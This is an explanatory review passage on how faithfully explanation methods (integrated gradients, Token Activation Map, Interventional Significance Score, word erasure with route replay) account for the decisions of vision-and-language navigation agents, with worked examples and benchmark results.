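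A computer approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of steps. In the saturation example, 20 evenly spaced steps give a score of 0.90, and 100 give 0.98, if the gradient counts as 0 at the corner where the function becomes flat. The correct score is 1, so the shortfall is the approximation error. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total for every model and using more steps if it is wrong. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the correct total, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

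Chen and colleagues normally use 100 steps, but they had enough GPU memory for only 20 when running Rec-VLN-BERT on RxR. The approximation is therefore coarsest for some of the longest instructions in the benchmark.

Makowski and colleagues adapted the method to VLM-based navigation models. They keep the original output tokens y₁ to yₙ fixed and explain their average log-probability:

F = (1/n) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | input)

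The baseline is a corrupted version of the input. The resulting heatmaps were diffuse, possibly because the gradients fade over the long path from the output back to the pixels.

### Token Activation Map

A VLM can also be explained through its output vocabulary. Its last layer stores one weight vector for every token it can generate. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its current internal vector by each of these weight vectors, and a higher result makes the token more likely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, apply the same multiplication to the internal vectors of the image patches. If Fᵥ contains the patch vectors and wₜ is the weight vector for token t, the initial map is:

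A = ReLU(Fᵥ wₜ)

A patch scores highly for "stairs" if its vector matches the weight vector for "stairs". In these models, Grad-CAM produces the same map because the gradient of the token's raw score is the weight vector.

These maps often highlight objects that belong to earlier words. In one example, the map for "fork" also highlights a plate, because "plate" came earlier in the text. Token Activation Map (TAM) removes this overlap in four steps:

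1. It makes an initial map for the token and for every earlier token, including those in the prompt.
2. It averages the earlier maps, giving more weight to tokens that are more closely related to the current one. Earlier copies of the same token get no weight.
3. It multiplies this average by a factor s and subtracts it from the current map. The factor is the one that makes the squared difference between the two maps as small as possible.
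4. It smooths the result with a filter that favours the middle values in each 3 × 3 block of patches, and sets negative values to zero.

For example, suppose the map for "fork" has values of 4 on the plate, 3 on the fork and 0 on the tablecloth, and the average of the earlier maps has values of 4, 0 and 0. The best factor is then 1, and the subtraction leaves 3 on the fork and 0 elsewhere.

The cleaner map is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. If the model predicted "fork" partly because of the plate, the subtraction removes a real cause from the map. In navigation, the earlier tokens include the instruction, so the method could remove the stairs from the explanation of a forward move that depended on them. More generally, a patch vector that matches "stairs" suggests the model has represented the stairs there, but the model may not have used that information to choose its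 move.

Li and colleagues tested only plausibility. Their main score is higher when maps overlap with outlines of the named objects and stay blank for words such as "the". On a set of captioned photographs, TAM scored 39.1% and Grad-CAM 30.1%. They argue that masking tests of faithfulness require too much computation and do not work for these models, because masking the image changes the generated text, which may no longer contain the original token. But a tester can keep the original tokens fixed and measure how their probability changes, as Makowski and colleagues do for integrated gradients.

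For navigation, Makowski and colleagues average the TAM maps over all the action tokens the model generates. The maps located objects well for tokens such as "screen", "stairs" and "door", but were diffuse and hard to interpret for "move forward", which has no matching object in the image. This is a serious weakness because a method for explaining navigation decisions needs to explain the moves.

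### Interventional Significance Score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, take a different approach with the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). They alter the image many times at random and record how much the action changes. They developed ISS for a model that controls a robot arm. For one moment in time, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original image and record its action, a*.
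2. Make a blurred copy of the image.
3. Draw N random masks, 100 by default. In each mask, every patch has a probability p of staying sharp, and the rest become blurred.
4. Run the model on each partly blurred image and compute the squared difference between the new action and a*. For mask k, call this difference δₖ.
5. Add δₖ to the running total of every patch that mask k blurred.
6. Divide each total by N(1 − p), the expected number of times that a patch was blurred.

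As a formula, with mᵢₖ equal to 1 if mask k kept patch i sharp and 0 if it blurred it:

ISSᵢ = (1 / (N(1 − p))) Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) δₖ

For videos, the method can skip frames and interpolate their scores. It requires no gradients or access to the model's internals.

An example scene has two patches, a door and a wall. Blurring the door changes the action by 4, whether or not the wall is blurred, and blurring only the wall changes nothing. If p = 0.5 and each of the four possible masks is drawn once, N(1 − p) = 2. The door scores (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The wall scores (0 + 4)/2 = 2 even though blurring it has no effect, because one of the masks that blurred it also blurred the door. ISS still ranks the door first. Subtracting the average change over all the masks, which is 2, gives the correct scores of 2 and 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the uncorrected scores only for ranking patches.

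Random sampling adds noise to these scores. With three camera views of 256 patches each, the method estimates the effects of 768 patches from 100 masks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average, so more masks should make it more precise. They nevertheless chose 100 masks over 150 or 200 because 100 produced the smallest average change in the robot's actions, which doesn't measure the accuracy of the scores. They also set p to 0.3, but describe p in one passage as the probability of keeping a patch and in another as the share of patches masked.

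The running time of ISS rises in proportion to the number of masks. One ordinary run of the model takes 0.079 seconds, while ISS takes 5.18 seconds with 100 masks and about 10.4 seconds with 200. ISS is therefore fast enough for studying recorded decisions but too slow for explaining decisions while the robot moves.

Makowski and colleagues extended ISS to navigation. They alter instructions by deleting words or replacing them with their opposites, and they blur past frames as well as current ones. They measure the change in action by comparing where the agent would end up:

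δₖ = (1/h) Σⱼ [MSE(aⱼ, ãⱼ) + λ∠(φⱼ, φ̃ⱼ)]

The sum runs over the h moves the model has planned. The first term compares the agent's positions after each move under the original and altered inputs, and the second compares the directions it faces. The factor λ puts turns and forward steps on a common scale.

This version can miss changes in the model's confidence. If blurring a doorway lowers the probability of a left turn from 0.9 to 0.6 and the agent still turns left, δₖ is zero. For the original version, Zhang and colleagues assume that the model has one preferred action with a fixed amount of random variation around it. When there are two good actions, such as passing a table on either side, comparing averages can hide a switch from one to the other.

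## Scoring word importance by erasing words along a fixed route

Chen and colleagues adapted their method for scoring word rankings from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text models.

ERASER contains seven datasets. Models have to judge, for example, whether a film review is positive, whether a source supports or refutes a claim, or what a clinical trial found about a treatment. The average input length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens across datasets. Annotators marked the words or sentences that support each answer, and DeYoung and colleagues compare these markings with the model's rationales to measure plausibility. To measure faithfulness, they ignore the markings and calculate COMP by erasing the k words that the explanation ranks highest, and SUFF by keeping only those words.

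A fall in probability means little on its own, because erasing almost any words can disturb a model's output. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored random rankings. In a model that checked claims against sources, erasing the words with the most attention lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.037 on average, and erasing random words lowered it by 0.034. For that model, attention was hardly better than chance at finding the words that the answer depended on. Erasing the words ranked highest by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of a text, lowered the probability by 0.212.

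In all seven tasks, the model processes a text once and gives one answer, so it has no other access to a word that a tester erases. A navigation agent instead makes a series of decisions and carries information from one to the next.

### Words that stay in the agent's memory

Erasing a word only at step t can fail because the agent's state may already contain information from that word, as with "living" in the kitchen instruction. This can happen before the agent moves in Rec-VLN-BERT, whose state starts as a summary of the whole instruction.

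A benchmark that erased words this late could therefore penalise an explanation for correctly picking out a decisive word.

If words are erased from the start and the agent walks freely, a later change in its actions could come from the missing words or from new surroundings. For example, without "living room" in its instruction, the agent might enter a bedroom at the first step. At the second step it would then see different views and doorways, and the left turn that needed explaining might not be available.

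### Replaying the route

Chen and colleagues erase the words from the start but make the agent repeat its original route. To score the explanation of one decision, at step t, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the agent with the full instruction. Record every action up to step t and the probabilities at step t.
2. Use the explanation method to rank the words by their importance to the decision at step t.
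3. Make an altered instruction by erasing the top k words, or by keeping only those words.
4. Put the agent back at the start with the altered instruction. At each step before t, let the model process the views and update its state, but move the agent by the recorded action, whatever the model now prefers.
5. At step t, let the model process the views once more, and compare its new probabilities and preferred action with the original ones.

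The agent reaches step t by the same path, with the same views and options, whether or not words are erased. Any change in its decision therefore comes from the erasure, which can affect the model at step t or through the state it built up on the way. For Rec-VLN-BERT, the initial state also has to be computed from the altered instruction, because it summarizes the instruction and would otherwise retain information from the erased words.

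The replay follows the agent's own route rather than the dataset's correct path, so the procedure can score explanations of both correct and incorrect moves.

Fixing the route also limits each step's score to the agent's choice at that step. The words "living room" may be the reason the agent entered the living room, but the replay puts the agent there even when those words are erased. Their score for the second step therefore measures only their effect on where the agent goes next. Their effect on the earlier move is part of the first step's score.

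Each decision needs its own replay, because each has its own explanation and so its own altered instruction. Scoring all the decisions in a six-step episode takes 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 model steps for each kind of alteration. The benchmark uses four kinds (erasing or keeping the top words, each done in two ways), for a total of 84 steps per explanation method. This takes little compute, and the model needs no further training.

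VLM-based models receive the instruction afresh in each prompt, so a word deleted from the prompt is normally gone. A tester can also edit their past frames directly, without a replay. In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) use such edits to test whether models rely on the landmarks in their instructions. Each of their 7,228 samples fixes one moment on a route, with the current view and four earlier ones. For models that use past views, they hide the landmark in the current view, the four earlier views, or all five. Hiding a black chair only in the current view would leave it visible in memory, just as deleting "living" at the second step leaves the living room in EnvDrop's state.

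### The four scores

In the formulas below, I is the full instruction, R is the rationale (the k highest-scoring words), and I∖R is the instruction without those words. The agent originally chose action aₜ at step t, and pₜ is the probability that the model assigns to that action at that step.

COMP = pₜ(aₜ | I) − pₜ(aₜ | I∖R)

SUFF = pₜ(aₜ | I) − pₜ(aₜ | R)

The other two scores record only whether the most probable action changes:

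DFw/oR = 1 if the action under I∖R differs from aₜ, and 0 otherwise

DFw/R = 1 if the action under R differs from aₜ, and 0 otherwise

DFw/oR and DFw/R stand for "decision flip without rationale" and "decision flip with rationale". A good explanation has a high COMP and DFw/oR, because erasing the words that caused a decision should weaken or change it. It also has a low SUFF and DFw/R, because the decision should stay the same if those words are kept. COMP and SUFF can be negative if the model becomes more confident in its original action after some of the words are erased. Averaged over many decisions, the flip scores give the percentage of decisions that changed.

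DFw/oR extends a simpler score from *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021), which removes only the most important word and counts how often the model's answer changes. Across the paper's unmodified text classifiers, removing the word with the most attention changed 5.4% or 8.4% of answers, depending on the type of attention. Ranking words by attention multiplied by its gradient raised this to 8.2% or 11.7%. With so few changes, most answers stay the same whichever explanation is used. Removing several words at once changes more answers, which gives a benchmark more to compare.

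### An invented decision with two explanations

The numbers in this example are invented. The agent has the instruction "Go to the living room, then turn left, stop near the stove inside the kitchen". At the second step it is in the living room and can take a doorway on the left, a corridor on the right or a glass door ahead, or stop. It goes left. One explanation scores "left" and "kitchen" highest, while a rival scores "living" and "room" highest. To keep the example short, k is 2.

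| Words the model receives | Left | Right | Ahead | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| All except "left" and "kitchen" | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Only "left" and "kitchen" | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| All except "living" and "room" | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Only "living" and "room" | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The altered instructions apply from the start of the route, and the replay takes the agent into the living room in every case. The scores follow by subtraction from 0.80 and by checking which action is now the most probable:

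| Explanation | COMP | DFw/oR | SUFF | DFw/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" and "kitchen" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| "living" and "room" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 | 1 |

The explanation that highlights "left" and "kitchen" is better on all four scores. The agent would take the corridor if those words were erased, and it still goes left when it receives only those two words. An agent standing in a living room stops if it receives only "living room".

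Erasing "living" and "room" lowers the probability of the left turn from 0.80 to 0.55, but the agent still turns left because no other option is nearly as probable. COMP reflects this drop, while DFw/oR is 0, as it would be if the words had no influence.

A flip can also exaggerate a small effect. Suppose the original probabilities had been 0.41 for left and 0.40 for right. An erasure that moved 0.02 from left to right would change the action, so DFw/oR would be 1 even though COMP would be only 0.02. Flip scores therefore depend partly on how close the probabilities of the top two actions were before the erasure. They are most useful for comparing explanation methods on the same model and the same decisions.

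Replaying the route affects the score in this example. If the tester had removed "living" and "room" only at the second step, the state would still have contained them, and the probability of going left might have been 0.79, which would have made COMP 0.01 instead of 0.25.

### How many words to erase

Chen and colleagues follow ERASER in setting k, the number of words erased, to the average number of words that people marked as the reason for a decision. This is 4 on R2R, and on RxR it is 25 in familiar buildings and 26 in unseen ones. The explanation method determines which words are erased, so matching the words people marked does not directly improve its score.

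Instruction length only partly explains why RxR rationales have 25 words and R2R rationales have four. Four words are about 13% of an average R2R instruction, while the RxR rationales are about 23% of theirs. The RxR markings come from Landmark-RxR, for which people matched sub-instructions to the stretches of path they describe, according to *Grounded Entity-Landmark Adaptive Pre-training for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023). An RxR rationale is therefore probably a whole phrase or sentence, including words such as "you" and "the", rather than a few key words.

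SUFF and DFw/R alter the instruction far more than the other two scores. Keeping four words out of 30 means erasing 26, and on RxR, keeping 26 out of 113 means erasing 87.

With a single value of k, the scores also don't depend on the order of words within the rationale. If "left" is the decisive word, a method that ranks it first scores the same on R2R as one that ranks it fourth, provided their other three words are the same. A method that ranks it fifth gets no credit for it, just like one that ranks it last. ERASER reduces this problem in its main comparisons by averaging over erasures of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. For a 30-word instruction, the last three would be three, six and 15 words. Chen and colleagues used only one value of k for each set of instructions. They also left out the random ranking, so their scores show how the methods rank but not how far any of them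 exceeds chance.

### Deleting words or replacing them

A tester can erase a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a neutral token. Deletion shortens the instruction and moves the later words forward, while replacement preserves the length and the position of every other word. Deleting "left" and "kitchen" turns the example instruction into "Go to the living room, then turn, stop near the stove inside the". Replacing them leaves two blanks, which signal that words are missing.

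Chen and colleagues test both deleting words and replacing them, then average the results. They replace words with a mask token for Rec-VLN-BERT and an unknown-word token for EnvDrop. If deletion lowers the probability of an action by 0.6 and replacement lowers it by 0.4, COMP is 0.5. If only deletion changes the action, the decision counts as half a flip.

They attribute the choice of these two operations to Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but that paper does not recommend both equally. Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from short texts and measured how much accuracy two kinds of transformer lost. Replacing the words with mask tokens lowered accuracy relatively little, as did stopping the transformer from attending to them. In one comparison, deleting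 the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention did. Since the removed words were the same, the extra loss came from the method of removal.

For ordinary models, Hase and colleagues recommend mask tokens or blocked attention, and they recommend deletion only for models trained on texts with missing words. Averaging makes the navigation scores depend less on the side effects of either operation but does not remove those effects.

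### Why not train a second model?

To score explanations of machine translation, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a second model, the proxy, on only the highlighted words. A translation system resembles a navigation agent in that it makes a series of decisions, each depending on the original sentence and on the words it has already produced. The test has three stages:

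1. For every word that the translation system produces in a large training set, use the explanation method to pick the k most important words from the original sentence and the k most important from the translation so far.
2. Train a proxy model to predict the system's next word from these words alone.
3. Test the proxy on new sentences. The better it predicts the system's choices, the better the explanation method.

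Li and colleagues report the proxy's perplexity, which is lower when its predictions are better. A perplexity of 5 means the proxy is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. With k set to 1 on German-to-English translation, the words chosen by removing each word in turn and measuring the effect gave a perplexity of 5.5. The gradient norm gave 10.7, attention 13.8, and gradient times input 119.5.

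Chen and colleagues rejected this approach partly because of the compute it requires, since every explanation method needs its own proxy. Generating explanations for the training set can take even more compute than training the proxy. For a navigation training set of 10,000 instructions with six decisions each, integrated gradients with 100 steps would need six million forward and backward passes before proxy training could begin. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, call the approach intractable for methods of this kind.

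Their other objection is that a proxy may reach the same outputs by different reasoning, as two sorting algorithms do. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, describe a related weakness, which is that an explanation can leak the answer. For example, a method could highlight the first word of the instruction whenever the agent goes left and the last word whenever it goes right. A proxy would learn this code and predict the agent's turns perfectly, although neither word had influenced them. Erasure tests would expose the method, because the original agent never learned the code and would gain nothing from receiving the first word alone. Lyu and colleagues still consider prediction a sensible test of faithfulness if researchers control for leaks.

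Li and colleagues also found evidence in favor of proxies. They gave the highlighted words to the original translation system and masked everything else, which is close to what SUFF does. Perplexity rose from 5.5 to 54.3 for the best explanation method and from 13.8 to 196.9 for attention. The rankings also became unstable. They repeatedly drew random samples from their Chinese-to-English test data and checked whether the four explanation methods ranked in the same order as on the full set. Without a trained proxy, the order matched in only 75.4% of samples, even when the samples were as large as the full set. With a proxy, it matched in at least 97.1% of samples, even when they contained only 1% of the data.

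This result is a reason for caution about SUFF, but navigation is an easier case. With k set to 1, the translation system saw at most two words and had to choose among more than 11,000. A navigation agent on R2R keeps four words and its full view of the surroundings, and it chooses among a few directions. Li and colleagues attribute the poor performance to how heavily translation depends on context, and contrast it with classification, where others had used the original model in this way.

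### Why not test for consistency?

Ding and Koehn use two tests to check whether importance scores stay the same when the model's reasoning should stay the same. They run the tests on language models, which predict the next word of a text.

The input test replaces some words with others that should play the same role. Ding and Koehn's example changes "The nun bought the son a gift because" to "The woman bought the boy a gift because". If the model continues with "she" both times, "nun" and "woman" should have similar scores, and so should "son" and "boy". The model test keeps the text the same, trains a smaller model to imitate the original, and compares the explanation method's scores for the two models. Ding and Koehn compare importance scores in both tests, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated scores, although Chen and colleagues describe the model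 test as a comparison of outputs.

The best method in the input test depended on the architecture. When the model predicted a female pronoun for sentences like the one about the nun, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.74 on an LSTM and 0.54 on a transformer. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of the input with added noise, had a correlation of 0.56 on the LSTM and 0.78 on the transformer. A ranking of explanation methods for EnvDrop may therefore not hold for Rec-VLN-BERT. Chen and colleagues scored the methods separately for each model.

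In the model test, average correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.69. Low values are hard to interpret because Ding and Koehn's four-layer imitation of a 16-layer transformer may have learned to make the same predictions in another way. If it did, a faithful method should give different scores for the two models. Chen and colleagues reject the model test for this reason, which is also one of their reasons for rejecting proxies.

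They reject the input test because a method can pass it without being faithful. Lyu and colleagues also argue that failing it proves little. Their example is an image classifier that recognises two similar cats, one by its body shape and the other by its ears. Likewise, a navigation agent might stop correctly for both "stop at the stove" and "stop at the oven", but rely on the object's name in one case and the length of the route in the other. A faithful explanation would differ between the two instructions, and the test would penalise that difference.

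Erasure doesn't require a model that imitates the agent or a second instruction that should work the same way. But Jacovi and Goldberg connect it with the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, which fails when an instruction mentions the stove twice.

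## What the word-erasure benchmark found

Chen and colleagues applied six explanation methods to EnvDrop and Rec-VLN-BERT, on R2R and the English part of RxR, in familiar and unseen buildings. For the unseen buildings, R2R has 2,349 instructions and RxR has 4,551. If the agents' routes are about as long as the expert ones, each model makes roughly 14,000 decisions there on R2R and 41,000 on RxR. The researchers used a released copy of Rec-VLN-BERT for R2R and trained the other three models themselves.

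The table below gives results for unseen buildings. The first number in each cell is the percentage of decisions that changed when the method's top words were removed (DFw/oR, higher is better). The second is the percentage that changed when only those words remained (DFw/R, lower is better).

| Method | R2R, Rec-VLN-BERT | R2R, EnvDrop | RxR, Rec-VLN-BERT | RxR, EnvDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 28.7 / 47.0 | 21.3 / 49.8 | 47.2 / 43.8 | 38.5 / 51.0 |
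| Vector norms | 29.4 / 46.0 | 26.7 / 46.0 | 49.7 / 41.4 | 43.2 / 44.8 |
| Gradient norm | 36.3 / 41.0 | 25.1 / 47.7 | 54.5 / 34.6 | 48.3 / 39.8 |
| Gradient × input | 35.4 / 42.0 | 47.5 / 37.5 | 46.9 / 41.4 | 76.2 / 27.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.0 / 40.8 | 38.6 / 38.9 | 50.1 / 42.7 | 67.9 / 28.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1 / 31.1 | 49.4 / 35.8 | 73.4 / 23.4 | 72.0 / 23.9 |

With Rec-VLN-BERT on R2R, erasing the four words that integrated gradients ranked highest changed 48.1% of decisions, while erasing the four with the most attention changed 28.7%. The probability scores, COMP and SUFF, put the methods in almost the same order. Here they are in percentage points, again for unseen buildings:

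| Method | R2R, Rec-VLN-BERT | R2R, EnvDrop | RxR, Rec-VLN-BERT | RxR, EnvDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 18.5 / 35.0 | 10.1 / 32.7 | 33.8 / 30.5 | 22.0 / 31.7 |
| Vector norms | 19.2 / 34.1 | 14.4 / 29.2 | 35.9 / 28.4 | 26.0 / 26.3 |
| Gradient norm | 24.5 / 29.7 | 13.7 / 30.7 | 40.0 / 22.9 | 30.6 / 21.6 |
| Gradient × input | 23.8 / 30.5 | 30.9 / 21.6 | 33.3 / 28.5 | 52.4 / 9.2 |
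| Grad-CAM | 24.3 / 29.8 | 23.8 / 22.6 | 35.4 / 29.9 | 45.5 / 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 34.3 / 21.3 | 32.2 / 20.2 | 56.4 / 12.0 | 49.9 / 7.0 |

All 48 flip rates are higher in unseen buildings than in familiar ones. For example, the familiar-building rates for integrated gradients with Rec-VLN-BERT on R2R are 44.2% and 28.5%. Greater faithfulness would raise the first rate but lower the second, so a change in faithfulness alone can't explain why both rose. More likely, the models were less confident in their decisions in unseen buildings, so any change to the instruction was more likely to alter those decisions.

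### Do gradients beat attention?

Integrated gradients beat both attention methods on all four faithfulness scores, for both models, on both datasets, in familiar and unseen buildings. Whether the other three gradient methods are more faithful than the attention methods depends on the model.

The clearest exception is gradient times input with Rec-VLN-BERT on RxR. Erasing the words it ranked highest changed 46.9% of decisions, compared with 47.2% for attention weights and 49.7% for vector norms. With about 41,000 decisions, chance would move each rate by around a quarter of a point, or somewhat more because decisions within an episode are related. The gap with attention weights is therefore negligible, but the gap with vector norms is probably real. The order was the same in familiar buildings, at 41.8%, 43.1% and 45.0%. When only the highest-ranked words remained, gradient times input did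 slightly better than attention weights and tied with vector norms.

Grad-CAM barely does better in the same setting. It leads vector norms by 0.4 points on flips after erasure but trails them on the other three scores. With EnvDrop on R2R, the gradient norm is worse than vector norms on all four scores, an exception that Chen and colleagues note.

EnvDrop's results divide more clearly by whether a method's scores are signed. The three methods with signed scores (gradient times input, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients) did much better than the three without. On R2R, erasure guided by the worst signed method changed 38.6% of decisions, compared with 26.7% for the best unsigned method. On RxR, it was 67.9% compared with 48.3%.

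A plausible reason for this is that methods score better on COMP and DFw/oR when they find words that supported the chosen action. Suppose an agent turns left even though the word "right", from a later part of the instruction, made that turn less likely. An unsigned method may rank "right" near the top because the word had a strong influence. Erasing it makes the left turn more probable, which lowers COMP. A signed method would rank the word near the bottom.

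The gradient norm and gradient times input start from the same gradients and differ only in how they turn them into scores. With EnvDrop on R2R, that difference changes the result by 22 points (25.1% against 47.5%). With Rec-VLN-BERT on R2R, it changes the result by less than one point, and on RxR the unsigned gradient norm is ahead by 7.6 points. So the sign can't fully explain the results.

Gradient times input also rivals integrated gradients on EnvDrop. On flips after erasure, it trails by 1.9 points on R2R and leads by 4.2 on RxR. Integrated gradients remain better when only the top words are left. With Rec-VLN-BERT, gradient times input trails by 12.7 points on R2R and 26.5 on RxR. Chen and colleagues leave the question of why it does so well on EnvDrop to future work.

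One possible explanation is that EnvDrop responds almost linearly to its word embeddings, while the many layers of Rec-VLN-BERT saturate. If a model's output changes linearly as the embeddings grow from the baseline to their full values, the gradient is the same at every point along the path. The average gradient then equals the gradient at the full instruction, and with a baseline of zero the two methods give identical scores. Comparing the gradients at different points along the path would test this explanation.

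Raw attention does poorly in every breakdown of the results. In unseen buildings, it has the worst flip rate of the six methods in seven of eight comparisons, and in the eighth it nearly ties with gradient times input. Vector norms do better than raw attention every time, but mostly by a few points.

### Why scores are higher on RxR

Most scores are better on RxR than on R2R. For integrated gradients with Rec-VLN-BERT, flips after erasure rise from 48.1% on R2R to 73.4% on RxR. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to erasing more of the instruction on RxR (23%) than on R2R (13%).

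Those percentages come from human annotations, and the annotators of the two datasets had different tasks. For R2R, Chen and colleagues took the rationale length from a set of labels called LA-R2R. *Learning Disentanglement with Decoupled Labels for Vision-Language Navigation*, by Cheng, Dong and colleagues, introduced these labels for training. At each viewpoint on the correct path, an annotator marked the landmark words and action words that an agent should attend to when choosing its next move. For "go down the stairs", these were "the stairs" and "go down". In the training portion, labelled viewpoints have an average of 3.6 landmark words or 1.9 action words, and some have only one of the two kinds.

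For RxR, the lengths come from *Landmark-RxR* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Its 30 annotators spent about 2,700 hours cutting instructions into consecutive pieces and matching each piece to a stretch of the path. Every piece had to express an independent meaning and describe a clear end point, so "go toward the door" could stand alone but "go forward" could not. A typical piece is "Go forward and exit the room passing through the opened door". *Landmark-RxR* reports an average of 21 words per piece. The benchmark's average of 25 or 26 words per decision is a little higher, perhaps because longer pieces cover more steps and so are counted more often.

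With these lengths, Chen and colleagues let the explanation methods erase many more words on RxR than on R2R. Erasing more words changes more decisions even when the words are poorly chosen. On RxR, erasing the words selected by attention weights changed 47.2% of Rec-VLN-BERT's decisions, almost as many as integrated gradients changed on R2R, but this does not show that the two explanations are about equally faithful.

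The budget may not be the only cause. Keeping 23% of the words should preserve more decisions than keeping 13%, and for integrated gradients it did. But for attention weights on EnvDrop, the share of decisions that changed rose slightly, from 49.8% to 51.0%. The RxR models are also weaker navigators, and their decisions may be easier to change. Erasing several percentages of words on each dataset would have separated these causes.

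### Comparing integrated gradients with human rationales

The LA-R2R labels also allowed Chen and colleagues to put human rationales through the erasure test. They erased the words that annotators had marked for a decision, erased the same number of words chosen by integrated gradients, and compared the effects. These are the results for R2R in unseen buildings:

| Model | Rationale | DFw/oR | COMP | DFw/R | SUFF |
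|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rec-VLN-BERT | Integrated gradients | 49.1% | 34.9% | 31.8% | 21.8% |
| Rec-VLN-BERT | Human | 36.7% | 24.7% | 39.8% | 28.7% |
| EnvDrop | Integrated gradients | 50.2% | 31.9% | 34.0% | 18.1% |
| EnvDrop | Human | 28.3% | 15.5% | 41.5% | 24.4% |

Integrated gradients score best on every measure, including in familiar buildings, where erasing human rationales changed 34.8% of Rec-VLN-BERT's decisions and 25.3% of EnvDrop's. In one of the paper's illustrated routes, the human and integrated-gradients rationales differ sharply at the second and fourth steps. At both steps, keeping only the words from the human rationale changed the agent's decision, while keeping only those from integrated gradients did not.

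Erasing the words that human annotators chose still changed more decisions than erasing the words with the most attention, even though the annotators had never seen the models and were guessing what a sensible agent would use. The rates were 36.7% and 28.7% for Rec-VLN-BERT, and 28.3% and 21.3% for EnvDrop. The comparison is rough because the human test covers fewer steps and varies the number of words. The difference in steps probably matters little, since the scores for integrated gradients moved by only about a point between the full set and the smaller one.

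Two features of the annotations affect the human scores. First, the labels exist only for viewpoints on the expert path, so Chen and colleagues had to leave out every step where the agent was off that path. This excludes most of what an agent does after getting lost, but not the step where the agent goes wrong. Second, the labels mark the words for the correct action, even when the agent does something else. If the instruction calls for a left turn and the agent turns right, the annotator will have marked "turn left". The agent may well still turn right when those words are erased, and the human rationale then scores badly for a decision it wasn't meant to explain.

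Cheng and colleagues also labelled a phrase only once when it covered several viewpoints. For example, an instruction to go all the way up the stairs is labelled only at the bottom step. In the unseen validation set, 8,732 of the roughly 14,000 viewpoints on the paths have action labels. A viewpoint with no label of either kind has no human-labelled words to erase, so it can't be used to compare the two rationales. The agent may still be relying on "go up the stairs" to keep climbing at such a viewpoint.

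### Other words, or no words?

Chen and colleagues found that, in familiar buildings, about 65% of Rec-VLN-BERT's decisions stayed the same after the words in the human rationale were erased. They conclude that the model uses words outside the rationale to support nearly that share of its decisions. This inference goes too far, because a decision may also stay the same if the instruction repeats the erased information or if the decision needs no words at all, as in the corridor with one exit.

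The comparison with integrated gradients gives a firmer figure. In unseen buildings, erasing words chosen by integrated gradients changed 49.1% of Rec-VLN-BERT's decisions, while erasing the same number of human-chosen words changed 36.7%. At least 12.4% of decisions therefore changed only in the first case, and in those, erasing words that people had not marked made the difference. For EnvDrop, the minimum is 21.9%. The true shares could be considerably higher, but the results give no evidence that they are near 65%.

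That leaves up to half of the decisions unchanged by either erasure, and other results from the benchmark suggest that many of these depend little on particular words. When given only the four words with the most attention, out of about 30, Rec-VLN-BERT still made the same choice 53.0% of the time and EnvDrop 50.2% of the time. Attention weights were the worst of the six methods at choosing words to keep, so those four words probably did not determine all of these decisions.

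The same figures also weaken the paper's conclusion that Rec-VLN-BERT's reasoning is somewhat consistent with human explanations. Chen and colleagues base this on their finding that human rationales alone can support almost 62% of the model's decisions. In unseen buildings the share is 60.2%, only about seven points higher than the share supported by four words picked by attention. Other words could probably have supported most of the decisions that the human rationales did.

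The benchmark does not replay each route with a blank instruction. Doing so would show how many decisions stay the same without any words, and those decisions could then be set aside before comparing human and machine rationales.

Other studies from the same period suggest that agents rely on both habit and their instructions. Yang and colleagues found that biases from training have lasting effects on how agents behave, which fits the idea that some moves are habits. They also found that agents can connect simple descriptions of objects and rooms to what they see. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues found that indoor agents use both object words and direction words to make decisions. These findings show that agents use their instructions, but not what share of individual decisions depends on them.

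Chen and colleagues suggest that the models diverge from people because nothing in their training indicates which words to rely on, and recommend explicit guidance. Cheng and colleagues had already tried this by adding a training loss that uses the LA-R2R labels to push the model's attention towards the marked words and away from the rest. In their tests, a version of Rec-VLN-BERT with separate branches for landmarks and actions succeeded in 63.1% of unseen R2R episodes without the labels and 64.8% with them.

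The labels helped navigation slightly, but the gain doesn't show that the model learned to rely on the words people had marked. The loss acts on attention weights, which the benchmark found to be poor explanations of this model, and Pruthi and colleagues had trained models that gave little attention to words they still depended on. Running the erasure test on Rec-VLN-BERT before and after this training would take little effort and would show whether its decisions had become more sensitive to the marked words.

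### Later use of the benchmark

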